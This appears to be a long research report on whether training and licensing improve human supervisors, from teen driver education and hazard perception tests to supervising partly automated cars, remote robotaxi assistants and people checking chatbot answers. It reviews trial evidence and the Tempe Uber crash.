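The DRIVER trial is designed to avoid these confounders. It began enrolling learner drivers aged 16 and 17 in Pennsylvania in August 2024. The state does not require formal lessons, so the researchers can withhold them from some participants. Walshe and colleagues plan to assign 333 teenagers to each of three groups. One gets six hours with a professional driving instructor, another gets a two-hour online course on spotting hazards and paying attention, and the control group gets a two-hour online course on vehicle maintenance and seat belts. All three groups still go through the state's ordinary graduated licensing.

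Williams and colleagues calculate that a thousand teenagers are too few to compare crashes. Walshe and colleagues will instead use a smartphone app to count how often each new driver brakes hard per 100 miles, mainly in the first two months after the licence test. Earlier research has linked hard braking to crash risk, but a course could reduce hard braking without reducing crashes. Participants will also report their crashes in surveys. Walshe and colleagues expect the online course to do more to improve safety, because it concentrates on the mistakes that cause early crashes, but they expect the driving lessons to do more to raise the pass rate in the licence test.

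The researchers were still collecting data when the protocol was published in December 2025, and they expect to finish in December 2027. Because the app records mileage, the trial should show whether trained teenagers drive more safely per mile or just drive less, which DeKalb left unresolved. It will be less informative about early licensing, because teenagers who never get a licence contribute no braking data and a rate per 100 miles does not change when a course leads more teenagers to drive.

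## Did driving tests, staged licences or safer cars and roads do better?

Applicants for a driving licence must pass a test as well as take lessons. The test can keep dangerous drivers off the road only if the people who do badly on it are the people who would have crashed.

### Do test scores predict crashes?

This is hard to check, because people who fail may not drive alone until they pass. There is some evidence from Ohio, where some young applicants took a virtual driving assessment at the licensing centre immediately before the road test. *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination* describes a portable test of this kind, which a Midwestern state's licensing agency introduced in 2017 to identify applicants likely to fail the road test.

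Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) sorted the Ohio applicants into groups by the mistakes they made on screen. For the next year, they followed those who passed the road test that day. According to CHOP's *Predicting Crash Risk In Young Drivers*, crash risk was 10% below average for drivers with minor issues and 11% above average for drivers with major issues and dangerous behaviour.

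So the score predicts crashes, but weakly. If the average new driver had a 10% chance of crashing in the first year, the chance would be 9% in the better group and 11.1% in the worse one. Refusing licences to 1,000 people in the worse group would stop 111 drivers who were going to crash and 889 who were not. A score like this might help an agency decide who needs more practice, which is roughly what CHOP suggests, but it would be a poor reason to refuse anyone a licence.

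The true link between score and crashes is probably somewhat stronger than it appears in these figures. Applicants with major issues were more likely to fail the road test, so many of the worst drivers never entered the crash data. But 18-year-olds in the group with minor issues had a crash risk 16% above average, despite doing about as well on screen as younger applicants in the same group. Something the score didn't measure evidently raised their risk, perhaps their exemption from Ohio's compulsory lessons and restrictions.

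Another weakness of the ordinary road test is that it shows only what applicants can do while someone is watching. In Ohio, according to Walshe and colleagues, applicants steer around markers and then show an examiner that they can turn, reverse, signal, choose a lane and keep a safe distance. *Accident liability of novice drivers* (West and Hall, 1998) followed 809 British learners and found that instructors' ratings of their skill predicted who would pass. The full report, published by the British transport research company TRL, suggests that some drivers have adequate skill but a high crash risk because of their motives, and that examiners might learn to spot them.

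A large Californian trial from 1973 had a similar result. Researchers randomly assigned 12,000 high school students to learn from schoolteachers or commercial instructors, with either the standard six hours behind the wheel or ten. Students who took the longer course scored higher on the state's road test, as did those taught by commercial instructors, but neither group had fewer crashes, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Young men did better than young women on every training measure except attitudes, but then had worse records of crashes and traffic offences.

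California had also thought about replacing its road test with driving instructors' judgement. In a 1970 pilot study in four school districts, Harrington asked instructors to name the top tenth of their students. Of these, 85% passed the test on their first attempt, compared with 73% of all students. The department considered 85% too low and kept the test for everyone.

The pilot measured how well instructors agreed with examiners but did not look at crashes. The 15% who failed may have been dangerous, or they may have been good drivers who performed badly that day. Harrington could not tell how much of the disagreement came from the test itself, because nobody had measured how consistently it scored the same person. An employer vouching for its own AI overseers would face a similar problem, because agreement between its judgments and an official exam's results would be reassuring only if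 the exam predicted how many errors people let through.

### How the hazard perception test works

In November 2002 Britain added a hazard perception test to the theory exam that learner drivers must pass. Candidates watch short clips of traffic from the driver's viewpoint. In each clip at least one hazard develops, usually with clues beforehand. A hazard is an event that will force the driver to slow down or steer away, such as a car pulling out of a side road. Candidates press a button when they notice the hazard, and the earlier they press while it is developing, the higher they score.

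Since 2015 the licensing agency has used computer-generated clips instead of film. Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, showed 16 of them to 105 experienced drivers and 73 learners. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 out of 100 and the learners 48.3. Two clips did not separate the groups as expected, which is a good reason to test each new clip before using it to decide who gets a licence.

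The gap is small for people with at least ten years' more driving, possibly because learners now practise specifically for this test. As early as 2008, researchers found that 96% of candidates had used preparation materials, whereas many older drivers had never seen any.

A button press also depends on what a person considers dangerous. *Creating a hazard-based training and assessment tool for emergency response drivers* (Kroll, Mackenzie and colleagues) suggests that police drivers may notice a hazard early but wait to press because they are confident they can avoid it. *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike and driving* (Castro, Muela and colleagues, 2020) used a newer kind of test that avoids this problem. Each clip cut to black just as the hazard began, and people were asked what would happen next. The score is the share of correct answers, so reaction time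 does not matter. In an experiment with fire-engine drivers that Kroll and colleagues describe, predictions distinguished drivers with low crash risk from those with high risk, but button presses did not.

### Did the British test prevent crashes?

Helman and colleagues know of only two official hazard perception tests that researchers have checked against crashes, those of Great Britain and New South Wales. Introducing the British test reduced new drivers' crashes by an estimated 11.3% in the year after they qualified, excluding crashes during low-speed manoeuvres such as parking. One researcher estimated that this meant about 8,500 fewer damage-only collisions and 1,100 fewer injury collisions a year. The government also used the figure in *Hazard perception test wins road safety awards*, which reports that hazard perception training and testing "could account for an 11% reduction in collisions".

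Kroll and colleagues note that the lower end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval is only 0.3%, which implies an upper end a little above 20%. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the published figure.

It comes from the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, a six-year study that followed learners while the test was being introduced. The study did not randomly assign drivers to the new or old test, so other changes over the same years could have affected the result. It began with 42,851 learners, but received survey answers from just over 10,000 new drivers six months after they passed and from fewer than 2,000 after three years. Some of the drop is due to learners who never passed, but drivers who keep answering surveys may also be more careful than those who stop. The department warns that associations in the data are not necessarily causal.

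If the effect is real, the test may have kept the worst drivers off the road, or it may have led learners and instructors to practise looking for hazards. The test's designers were relying on it to encourage practice. In a report on the test's development, TRL argued that the best way to get people to train voluntarily was to require them to pass a test of the skill before they could get a licence.

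Helman and Weekley (2024), in *Driver2020*, report a randomised trial in Great Britain of five programmes offered to drivers aged 17 to 24, including three online modules on hazard perception for learners. None of the five reduced the number of crashes that participants reported in their first year, but only 3% to 16% of those offered a programme engaged with it. Even if hazard training cut crashes by 11.3% among people who used it, a 16% uptake would lower the rate for the whole group by 1.8%, too small a drop for this trial to detect.

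The learners in the control group also had to pass the official hazard perception test, and most would have practised for it. The trial therefore shows the effect of offering extra training to people who already had some, so it does not contradict the earlier estimate. Learners who used the modules needed fewer attempts to pass the theory test and reported less speeding in their first three months, but these differences were small and may reflect self-selection.

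### The RAPT trial in California

Most studies of hazard training don't include crash data. An NHTSA summary describes a 2015 review of 19 studies in drivers under 21. The training improved hazard perception in every study, but none of them measured crashes.

The main exception is *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016), which tested RAPT, a computer course that teaches new drivers where hidden hazards are likely to appear. The participants were 5,251 Californians aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their road test. Each of six licensing offices gave all participants the course one week and only a short test the next. This assignment was not strictly random, but the two groups were similar in sex, age and neighbourhood crash rates.

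Participants in the course spent about 17 minutes at the computer, including eight minutes of teaching. The average number of hazards they identified in nine road scenes rose from 2.0 to 6.8. Some of that gain may have come from taking the same test twice, since the comparison group took it only once.

Over the next year, the trained group had 0.082 crashes per driver and the comparison group had 0.089. This 8% difference could easily be due to chance. Trained young men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained young men, which was statistically significant. Trained young women had 10.7% more crashes than untrained young women, but this difference was not statistically significant.

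Thomas and colleagues call this perhaps the first encouraging evidence that a brief computer course can make new drivers safer. They had planned from the start to compare the sexes, so they did not simply search the data for a group with a good result. But there are several reasons to doubt the benefit for men:

- The evidence that the course affected men and women differently was borderline (p = 0.047), and it fell just short of significance in a more detailed version of the analysis.
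- Among 16-year-old men, the trained group had more crashes than the untrained one (0.096 per driver against 0.080), so the benefit appeared only at 17 and 18.
- The course had no measurable effect on traffic violations or on how soon drivers had their first crash.
- Participants' scores before the course, after it, and the improvement between them were all unrelated to crashes.

The most troubling finding is the lack of any link between scores and crashes. If RAPT worked by teaching people to spot hazards, those who learned most should have crashed least. A certificate based on the final score would have ranked these drivers by a measure with no visible connection to their safety. The trial might still be worth repeating with more drivers, because even a small benefit would justify eight minutes of teaching.

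### How graduated licensing works

Under graduated licensing, a teenager must typically hold a learner's permit for six months or more and practise for about 50 hours with an adult. The teenager can then drive without an adult but with restrictions, often on driving late at night or with friends of the same age. These restrictions end after about a year or at a certain age.

Licences are staged because new drivers learn mostly by driving, and are most dangerous while they do so. In *Learning to Drive Safely*, Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016) describe how crash risk jumps when teenagers start to drive alone, falls quickly over the first six months or 1,000 miles, and then declines more slowly for years. Practice with a parent does not fully prepare them. The parent chooses the route, warns of danger and discourages showing off, which can hide how poorly the learner would judge the same situations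 alone. A TRL review also found that experience after getting a licence lowers new drivers' risk more than age does.

Restrictions can reduce crashes without making anyone a better driver. Suppose a new driver covers 1,000 miles a month, 200 of them at night, and that each night mile is three times as dangerous as a day mile. The total risk equals that of 1,400 day miles (800 + 3 × 200). If the driver gives up the night trips, it falls to 800, a drop of 43%. If the driver moves half of the night trips to daytime and gives up the rest, it falls to 900, a drop of 36%. In both cases, the driver still gains experience in easier conditions.

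A 2011 study by Masten, Foss and Marshall compared fatal crashes across American states between 1986 and 2007. Where states restricted both night driving and passengers, 16-year-olds had a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes per person than where there was no graduated licensing, but 18-year-olds had a 12% higher rate. For all 16- to 19-year-olds together, the estimate was a 3% reduction, with an interval from an 8% reduction to a 3% increase.

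Additional deaths at 18 may therefore have offset some of the lives saved at 16. Teenagers who drive less at 16 have less experience at 18. Others may avoid the restrictions by waiting until 18, when many states let them get a full licence with little practice. The states with strict rules may also have differed in other ways that affected older teenagers. The study doesn't settle which of these explains the increase, but it shows why an evaluation that stops at age 17 can make graduated licensing look better than it is.

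Simons-Morton and Ehsani regard graduated licensing as the only policy shown to make young new drivers safer, but say it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from later licensing, more practice or the restrictions. In its *Young Driver Safety Report 2026*, the road safety charity Brake calls for Britain to adopt graduated licensing and argues that it has consistently reduced collisions and casualties. That claim is fair for the youngest drivers but too strong for teenagers as a whole.

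Tests and staged licences can also be combined. When Queensland, Australia, introduced graduated licensing in 2007, people who were already driving alone had to pass a hazard perception test to move from their first provisional licence to their second. According to the Monash University Accident Research Centre, the state has since moved the test to the end of the learner stage, so drivers now have to pass it before they can drive alone.

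An organisation could similarly start new overseers on cases where a missed error does little harm. Unlike a state licensing agency, it would also have to decide who handles the harder cases in the meantime.

### Testing older drivers

Many countries require drivers above a certain age to pass a medical or cognitive test to keep their licence. These tests certify drivers without teaching them anything, so they can only remove people from the road.

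Denmark introduced a cognitive test for older drivers, and *Cognitive screening older drivers does not produce safety benefits* compared fatal crashes across the country before and after. The number of older drivers involved in fatal crashes did not change significantly, but more older people were killed while walking, cycling or otherwise travelling without the protection of a car. These deaths did not increase among younger people, which makes a general worsening of conditions for pedestrians and cyclists less likely. The study's explanation is that screening led some older people to give up driving and travel in ways more dangerous for them.

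The study shows a change in deaths, but the change in travel is an inference. Fatal crashes among older drivers are also fairly rare in a small country, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result is evidence against a large reduction in deaths, but it doesn't prove that screening had no effect on driving.

Japan's experience was partly different. In 2017 it tightened its cognitive testing rules for older drivers, who can lose their licence if a doctor diagnoses dementia. According to Prova Education's *Can Mandatory Cognitive Testing for Older Drivers Help Prevent Car Crashes?*, up to the end of 2019 there were an estimated 3,670 fewer collisions than expected among drivers aged 70 or over, but 959 more injuries than expected among pedestrians and cyclists of the same age. The fall in collisions was among men. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give a net effect,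 because many collisions injure nobody.

Siren and Haustein reviewed the research and the rules in European Union countries in *Driving licences and medical screening in old age*, and found no evidence that the benefits of screening drivers by age outweigh the disadvantages. A licensing rule can also shift harm to people the test was never meant to affect. An evaluation that counted only crashes involving older drivers would have missed the additional deaths in Denmark.

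In California, drivers aged 55 or over can take an improvement course and receive cheaper insurance. Drivers who took it in 1988 had fewer crashes with injuries or deaths in the first six months than comparable drivers. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspected that safer drivers were choosing the course, and later comparisons mostly found no difference in such crashes. In 1995 the department concluded that graduates were at no lower risk of a serious crash than other drivers. Graduates did consistently get fewer traffic citations, so the certificate was a better indicator of obeying traffic laws than of driving safely.

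### What changes to cars and roads achieved

Some measures make driving safer without selecting or teaching drivers. Electronic stability control detects when a car starts to skid and brakes individual wheels to bring it back on course. A roundabout makes drivers slow down and removes the crossing and oncoming paths that lead to the most violent collisions at ordinary junctions.

*Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* (Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues, 2022) summarises 35 systematic reviews, almost all based on data from rich countries. Stability control reduced single-vehicle crashes by 49% (interval 42% to 55%), and converting junctions to roundabouts reduced crashes by 30% to 50%.

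These figures can't be compared directly with those for tests and training, because each percentage describes a different group of crashes.

| Measure | Estimated change | Crashes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard perception test, Great Britain | 11.3% fewer | New drivers' crashes, except at low speed |
| RAPT course, California | 8% fewer, compatible with no effect | All recorded crashes of new drivers aged 16 to 18 |
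| Strong graduated licensing, United States | 26% fewer at 16, 12% more at 18 | Fatal crashes per person of that age |
| Electronic stability control | 49% fewer | Single-vehicle crashes |
| Roundabouts | 30 to 50% fewer | Crashes at the converted junctions |

If single-vehicle crashes made up 30% of all crashes, for instance, stability control would reduce the total by about 15%. A roundabout that prevents 40% of crashes at a junction with five a year prevents two crashes a year. That may be very good value for the junction, but it barely changes a whole city's total. A licensing rule that prevents a much smaller share of crashes among all new drivers could save more lives than either.

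The studies also differ in strength, because roundabouts and stability control have not been tested in the kind of randomised trial in which most of driver education's apparent benefits disappeared. Engineers tend to rebuild a junction after a bad run of crashes, and crashes would usually fall somewhat even if they left it alone. The first buyers of cars with stability control may also have driven differently from other people. Good studies try to correct for these biases, which could not easily account for a reduction of nearly half, but the exact percentages are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest.

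Physical measures don't always help either. One review in the collection found that red-light cameras reduced right-angle collisions by about 10% but increased rear-end collisions by about 40%, probably because drivers braked suddenly to avoid a fine. Total crashes rose by about 15%. Another review of these cameras found fewer crashes with casualties. Fisa and colleagues put more emphasis on changing behaviour than on engineering, but the behavioural measures that did well were mainly enforcement, such as sobriety checkpoints, which reduced crashes by 17%.

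New drivers offer a fairer comparison because both education and licensing rules have been used to try to make them safer. Helman and Weekley conclude that changes to the licensing system, including staged privileges and hazard perception tests, have improved safety more than driver education has. This may be partly because a night-driving limit or a compulsory test applies to every new driver, while at least 84% of those offered one of the Driver2020 programmes did not engage with it.

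## Does training help people supervise partly automated cars?

Partly automated cars turn the driver into an overseer. The usual system, known as partial automation or Level 2, combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers. The driver remains responsible throughout and has to notice when the system is about to make a mistake, then brake or steer, often within a few seconds and without a warning.

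Drivers of partly automated cars often need to step in. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, cite road tests of five partly automated systems in which something went wrong about once every eight miles, mostly with lane keeping. People also react more slowly when they supervise than when they drive. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using a hands-off system began to brake or steer later than in manual driving and came closer to a collision.

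Some researchers think drivers should have to learn how to supervise partly automated cars. Casner of NASA and Hutchins of the University of California San Diego proposed minimum training standards based on the experience of pilots, according to Carrier Management's *Should drivers using vehicles with autonomous features be trained on those features* (2019). Wang (2026) found that there were still no widely agreed standards.

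### What drivers learn from a course

Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to American motoring clubs. In the first, 60 drivers learned what three assistance systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they become unreliable. A third of the drivers took only this basic course, a third also got feedback on practice questions, and a third also learned about distraction and overtrust. Test scores rose in every group. The average score on adaptive cruise control rose from 70% to 82% in the basic group and from 62% to 91% in the feedback group.

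The drivers then had to decide in a simulator whether to switch the system off in fog, a dark tunnel, faded lane markings and other conditions in which the systems are unreliable. In two of the eight scored situations nothing was wrong, so switching off counted as a mistake. Drivers who had gained 29 points on the cruise control test did not make significantly better decisions than those who had gained 12.

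The second experiment, with another 60 drivers, compared video lessons with lessons in a real car, and demonstrations with practice. Lessons in the car raised knowledge more than video lessons did, but Zhang and colleagues again found no evidence that any type of training led to significantly better decisions about when to switch off the automation. Some groups reacted faster or steered more steadily in some comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern.

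These results are weaker evidence against training than they may seem. Every driver took some kind of course, so the experiments can't show whether untrained drivers would have done worse. In the first experiment, the researchers had also programmed the systems to keep working in the fog and the tunnel, so drivers who saw them working had some reason to leave them on.

Earlier studies in the same review suggest that practice is more useful than reading. In one, drivers who practised with a collision warning system in a simulator behaved more safely than those who only read a manual. In another, information from owners' manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. The manuals may be part of the problem. Chengxin Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several carmakers' manuals and found that they described cruise control and lane keeping inconsistently.

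### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

Most courses list what a system cannot do. DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), in *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, compared that approach with a course that emphasised the driver's responsibility and with no training. All participants drove a simulator that monitored their attention.

When there were no signs of trouble on the road, drivers who had learned about their responsibility took fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at a distracting task than the other two groups. DeGuzman and Donmez also found that drivers who had learned about the car's limits took over more slowly than untrained drivers, possibly because they paused to work out whether the situation was on the list they had learned.

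The responsibility course also helped more in situations that it had covered, where drivers spent more time looking at the clues to what was coming. This is encouraging for courses about known failures, but less so for preparing drivers for failures that nobody has thought of.

In the thesis behind this work, DeGuzman (2023) found few differences between the two approaches in an online study. Interviews suggested that hearing about the systems' limits could put off people who had never used them. A course could therefore change how much people use automation as well as how well they supervise it, much as driver education changed how soon teenagers got their licences. Whether less use is good depends on whether the automation makes driving safer.

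Researchers at the University of Nottingham found a much larger effect when they taught drivers a routine for taking back control from an automated car. The training included a checklist called CHAT. According to the Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Driver training for future automated vehicles*, 90% of the trained drivers noticed a car following too closely during the handover, compared with 24% of those who had read an operating manual. The trained drivers also checked their mirrors more often before changing lanes.

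A checklist suits a handover that happens at a known moment and leaves the driver time to look around, but partial automation often doesn't allow for this. Wang cites research suggesting that drivers who have stopped paying attention need at least five seconds' warning to regain control safely, but a car that fails silently gives no warning.

Wang (2024) concluded that new drivers should be trained in hazard perception as well as in the automated system's limits. The experiment's hazard course came from a study of ordinary driving, so a version written for automated cars might work better.

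Any voluntary course would also have to attract drivers, and few of the road safety programmes did. When the University of Nottingham announced its results, Steve Gooding of the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, warned that drivers might just be left to read the manual, which hardly anyone does.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of instruction, held on a Swedish test track. The researchers asked 106 drivers to supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag. Seventy-six of the drivers were in a car that would not brake or steer for the obstacle, and 21 of those 76 (28%) hit it.

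All 76 participants had received instructions, and a system reminded them to watch the road. Sixteen read in a two-page manual that the driver had to supervise continuously and was responsible for safety. The other 60 had a 30-minute lesson, most of them between a day and two weeks earlier. The lesson explained that the car would not detect objects on the road and how to brake for them or steer around them. Half of this group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

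| Instruction | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| 30-minute lesson | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| 30-minute lesson | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Most of the drivers who crashed after the lesson said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Some had expected the car to brake, because it had made no mistakes until then.

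A short delay was enough to cause a crash. The obstacle came fully into view about three seconds before impact, and at 70 km/h a car covers about 58 metres in that time. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 24 metres, which leaves the driver 34 metres, or roughly 1.8 seconds, to decide and reach the pedal. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake on its own soon runs out of time to stop, but may still be able to steer around the obstacle.

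Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver must both look at a threat and understand that the car will not deal with it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who did not. But they gave these ratings after the drive, so those who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they failed to brake.

Inattention also played a larger part in the crashes than one would expect from the study's subtitle, *Incorrect Prediction Despite Eyes on Threat and Hands on Wheel*. Among those who crashed after the lesson, 38% had glanced away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle.

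The study shows that clear instructions do not prevent every crash, even when drivers receive them shortly before the danger. It can't show how many crashes the instructions prevented, because no uninstructed group faced the same danger. The first 30 drivers received only brief directions, but their car braked by itself, so nobody knows how many would have hit the obstacle. It is also hard to tell whether the lesson was better than the manual, because the manual group had only 16 drivers and the 95% confidence interval for its crash rate runs from about 11% to 59%.

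The 28% figure is not an estimate of what would happen on a public road, because the participants all worked for Volvo Cars, there was no other traffic, and test staff sat in the car. Two of those who crashed after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene, and some drivers thought hitting the target would probably not be dangerous.

### Monitoring, reminders and operating limits

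Reminders had a clearer effect on where people looked. Among the 30 drivers without them, 11 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, one looked away for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. None of the 16 drivers with the manual and reminders looked away for more than eight seconds. These 16 drivers got different instructions as well as reminders, so the manual may explain some of the difference.

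The hands-on-wheel requirement made drivers hold the wheel but did not reduce crashes. Cameras and sensors can detect that a driver is looking away or has their hands off the wheel, but not that the driver expects the car to brake. Training might still help with that. In DeGuzman and Donmez's experiment, everyone had attention monitoring, and the course on responsibility improved drivers' behaviour further.

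The way a system shares control can also affect how willing drivers are to intervene. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared drivers used to two kinds of steering assistance. Drivers whose systems switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations than drivers whose systems let them steer a little without switching off (*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, 2024). This is evidence about willingness, and the institute did not show that either design prevents more crashes.

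A carmaker can also stop people from using automation where it does not work well. The Hyundai system that Zhang and colleagues simulated could be activated only on interstate highways, so drivers did not have to remember to leave it off on country roads. This is harder to do for fog or faded lane markings, because the car must first recognise them. Blocking the automation also removes any benefit it would have had in those conditions.

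De Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology think people are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation. In a simulator, they tested having the human drive while an eye tracker monitors for distraction. The computer takes control only when the driver stops paying attention, so the driver doesn't have to supervise it.

### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

There is little evidence that training helps people supervise partly automated cars. In July 2024 IIHS published a study of Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. Crash rates for Nissan Rogues with and without the system differed most in the dark, but the cars with it were also more likely to have better headlights, which on their own reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%. The BMWs with partial automation also had more advanced front crash prevention, so the researchers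 could compare only crashes in which a car left its lane.

This is another case of self-selection, which affects the equipment as well as the buyers. Automatic emergency braking is easier to credit with preventing crashes than partial automation is, because it acts even when the driver hasn't noticed a hazard. Partial automation takes over routine driving, when most people would not have crashed anyway, and may make them less ready for the rare moment when they have to act.

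The cars were 5 to 11 years old, as the trade magazine F&I and Showroom points out, and newer systems could be more effective. IIHS's research director, Jessica Cicchino, considers safeguards against distraction the minimum. The crash data do not separate trained drivers from untrained ones, so they do not show whether training would help.

### The Tempe crash

Private motorists get little training, so we might learn little about professionals from their failures. But a professional operator also failed in March 2018, when an automated test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The system was meant to do all the driving on a mapped route while the operator supervised it from the driver's seat.

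The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The vehicle's operator had completed a three-week training programme and later refresher classes. On a closed course, trainees practised scanning for pedestrians away from crossings, using motorised dummies. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, and then satisfy a mentor on public roads.

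She had a valid driving licence, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance. The NTSB ruled out licensing, driving experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which was enough to prevent the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It described such prolonged distraction as typical of automation complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because it rarely fails.

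The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, each time discarding the record of where she had been. It could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crossing, although Uber trained its operators for that situation. When it recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. By then a crash was unavoidable, and the design did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking during tests. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements.

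About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB found that these weaknesses were part of an inadequate safety culture and contributed to the crash, as did poor oversight by Arizona's transport department.

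The operator already knew what she needed to know, so more instruction about the system or pedestrians probably wouldn't have helped. Nothing in the car reacted when she stopped watching. The crash shows that someone can pass realistic tests and later stop doing the job, but a single crash can't show how often trained operators fail or how many crashes they prevent.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also expanded its training, restored Volvo's automatic braking, and limited tests to 25 mph instead of 45, which cuts the braking distance by more than two-thirds. In the company's simulation of the crash, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian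 without an operator's help.

### Robotaxis and remote assistants

Commercial robotaxi services still sometimes keep a person in the car. Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026, but London's first service, run by Uber and Wayve, did not use it. Its cars have ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The cars still had licensed drivers in November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). A London Assembly committee wants the city's transport authority to control driverless permits and fleet sizes under national rules planned for 2027.

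CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) describes how safety drivers in Singapore learn to handle left-hand-drive cars and give feedback on how the vehicle performs. Their job therefore includes both driving and evaluating the system.

Other robotaxis rely on people in distant control rooms. *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026), an article on the Norwegian technology site Tu.no, describes staff who each look after several cars, sometimes from another country, and intervene with a steering wheel or buttons. An ordinary driving test, in which someone controls one car from inside it, does not assess whether they can understand an unfamiliar street through a camera or choose which of two stranded cars to help first.

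The number of cars per assistant may matter as much as the assistant's skill. Suppose each car needs help for one minute in every hour, at random times. When one car in a group of 10 needs help, the chance that at least one other does too is about 14%. In a group of 30, it is about 39%. Training might shorten each call, but the company decides how many cars each person watches.

Companies also decide where these workers are based. In August 2026, the autonomous trucking company Bot Auto said it would use remote assistants based in the United States and presented this as a safety measure (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*). Local staff may know the roads better and have a faster connection, but some calls will still have to wait if they are responsible for too many trucks.

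## Does training make people better at catching AI errors?

Training has a better chance of helping people who review AI output at a desk than drivers of partly automated cars, because reviewers usually have minutes to decide, while drivers may have only a second or two. Training can take several forms. General AI literacy courses explain how AI systems work and fail. Warnings tell people that the AI makes mistakes, or that they are likely to follow it too readily. Failure practice lets trainees work with a system that visibly gets things wrong, and onboarding teaches them where one specific model is reliable and where it isn't.

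Few researchers have compared trained people with untrained ones. At least two randomised studies from 2025 and 2026 included an untrained group and measured how often people followed wrong AI advice. One tested a short AI literacy text on 36 high school students, and the other tested warnings in three experiments with 616 participants in total. A third, non-randomised study compared school classes that had attended a workshop with classes that had not. None of the three studies involved professionals checking AI output in their own jobs.

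### General AI literacy

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) asked Estonian students in their final school year to solve eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's help. Four of its answers were correct and four were plausible but wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT.

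Students who had read the longer text accepted fewer of the wrong answers than the other group (48.7% compared with 55.9%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected more of the correct answers (36.8% compared with 19.1%), and that difference was statistically significant.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful improvement in detection, and the average student spent only about four minutes on the text. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people for reading the longer text in under 30 seconds. Only the trained group could lose members this way, which meant the final groups differed slightly from the randomly assigned ones. Removing the least attentive readers should have made the training look better, so it can't explain the disappointing result.

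Students who rejected a wrong answer usually failed to find the right one. Across both groups, they chose the correct option after 22 of 69 such rejections (32%), while guessing among the four remaining options would have produced about 25%. An overseer who suspects an error can often pass the case to a colleague, but these students had to answer alone.

An earlier experiment, by Morrill and Noetel in 2023, was more encouraging. They found that a five-minute text on AI literacy made university students less likely to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a real chatbot differently from the simulated systems used in earlier experiments.

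A longer course may do more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils in a French middle school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop that explained why chatbots produce wrong answers and had pupils practise judging and improving their own exchanges with one. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed to give a good answer.

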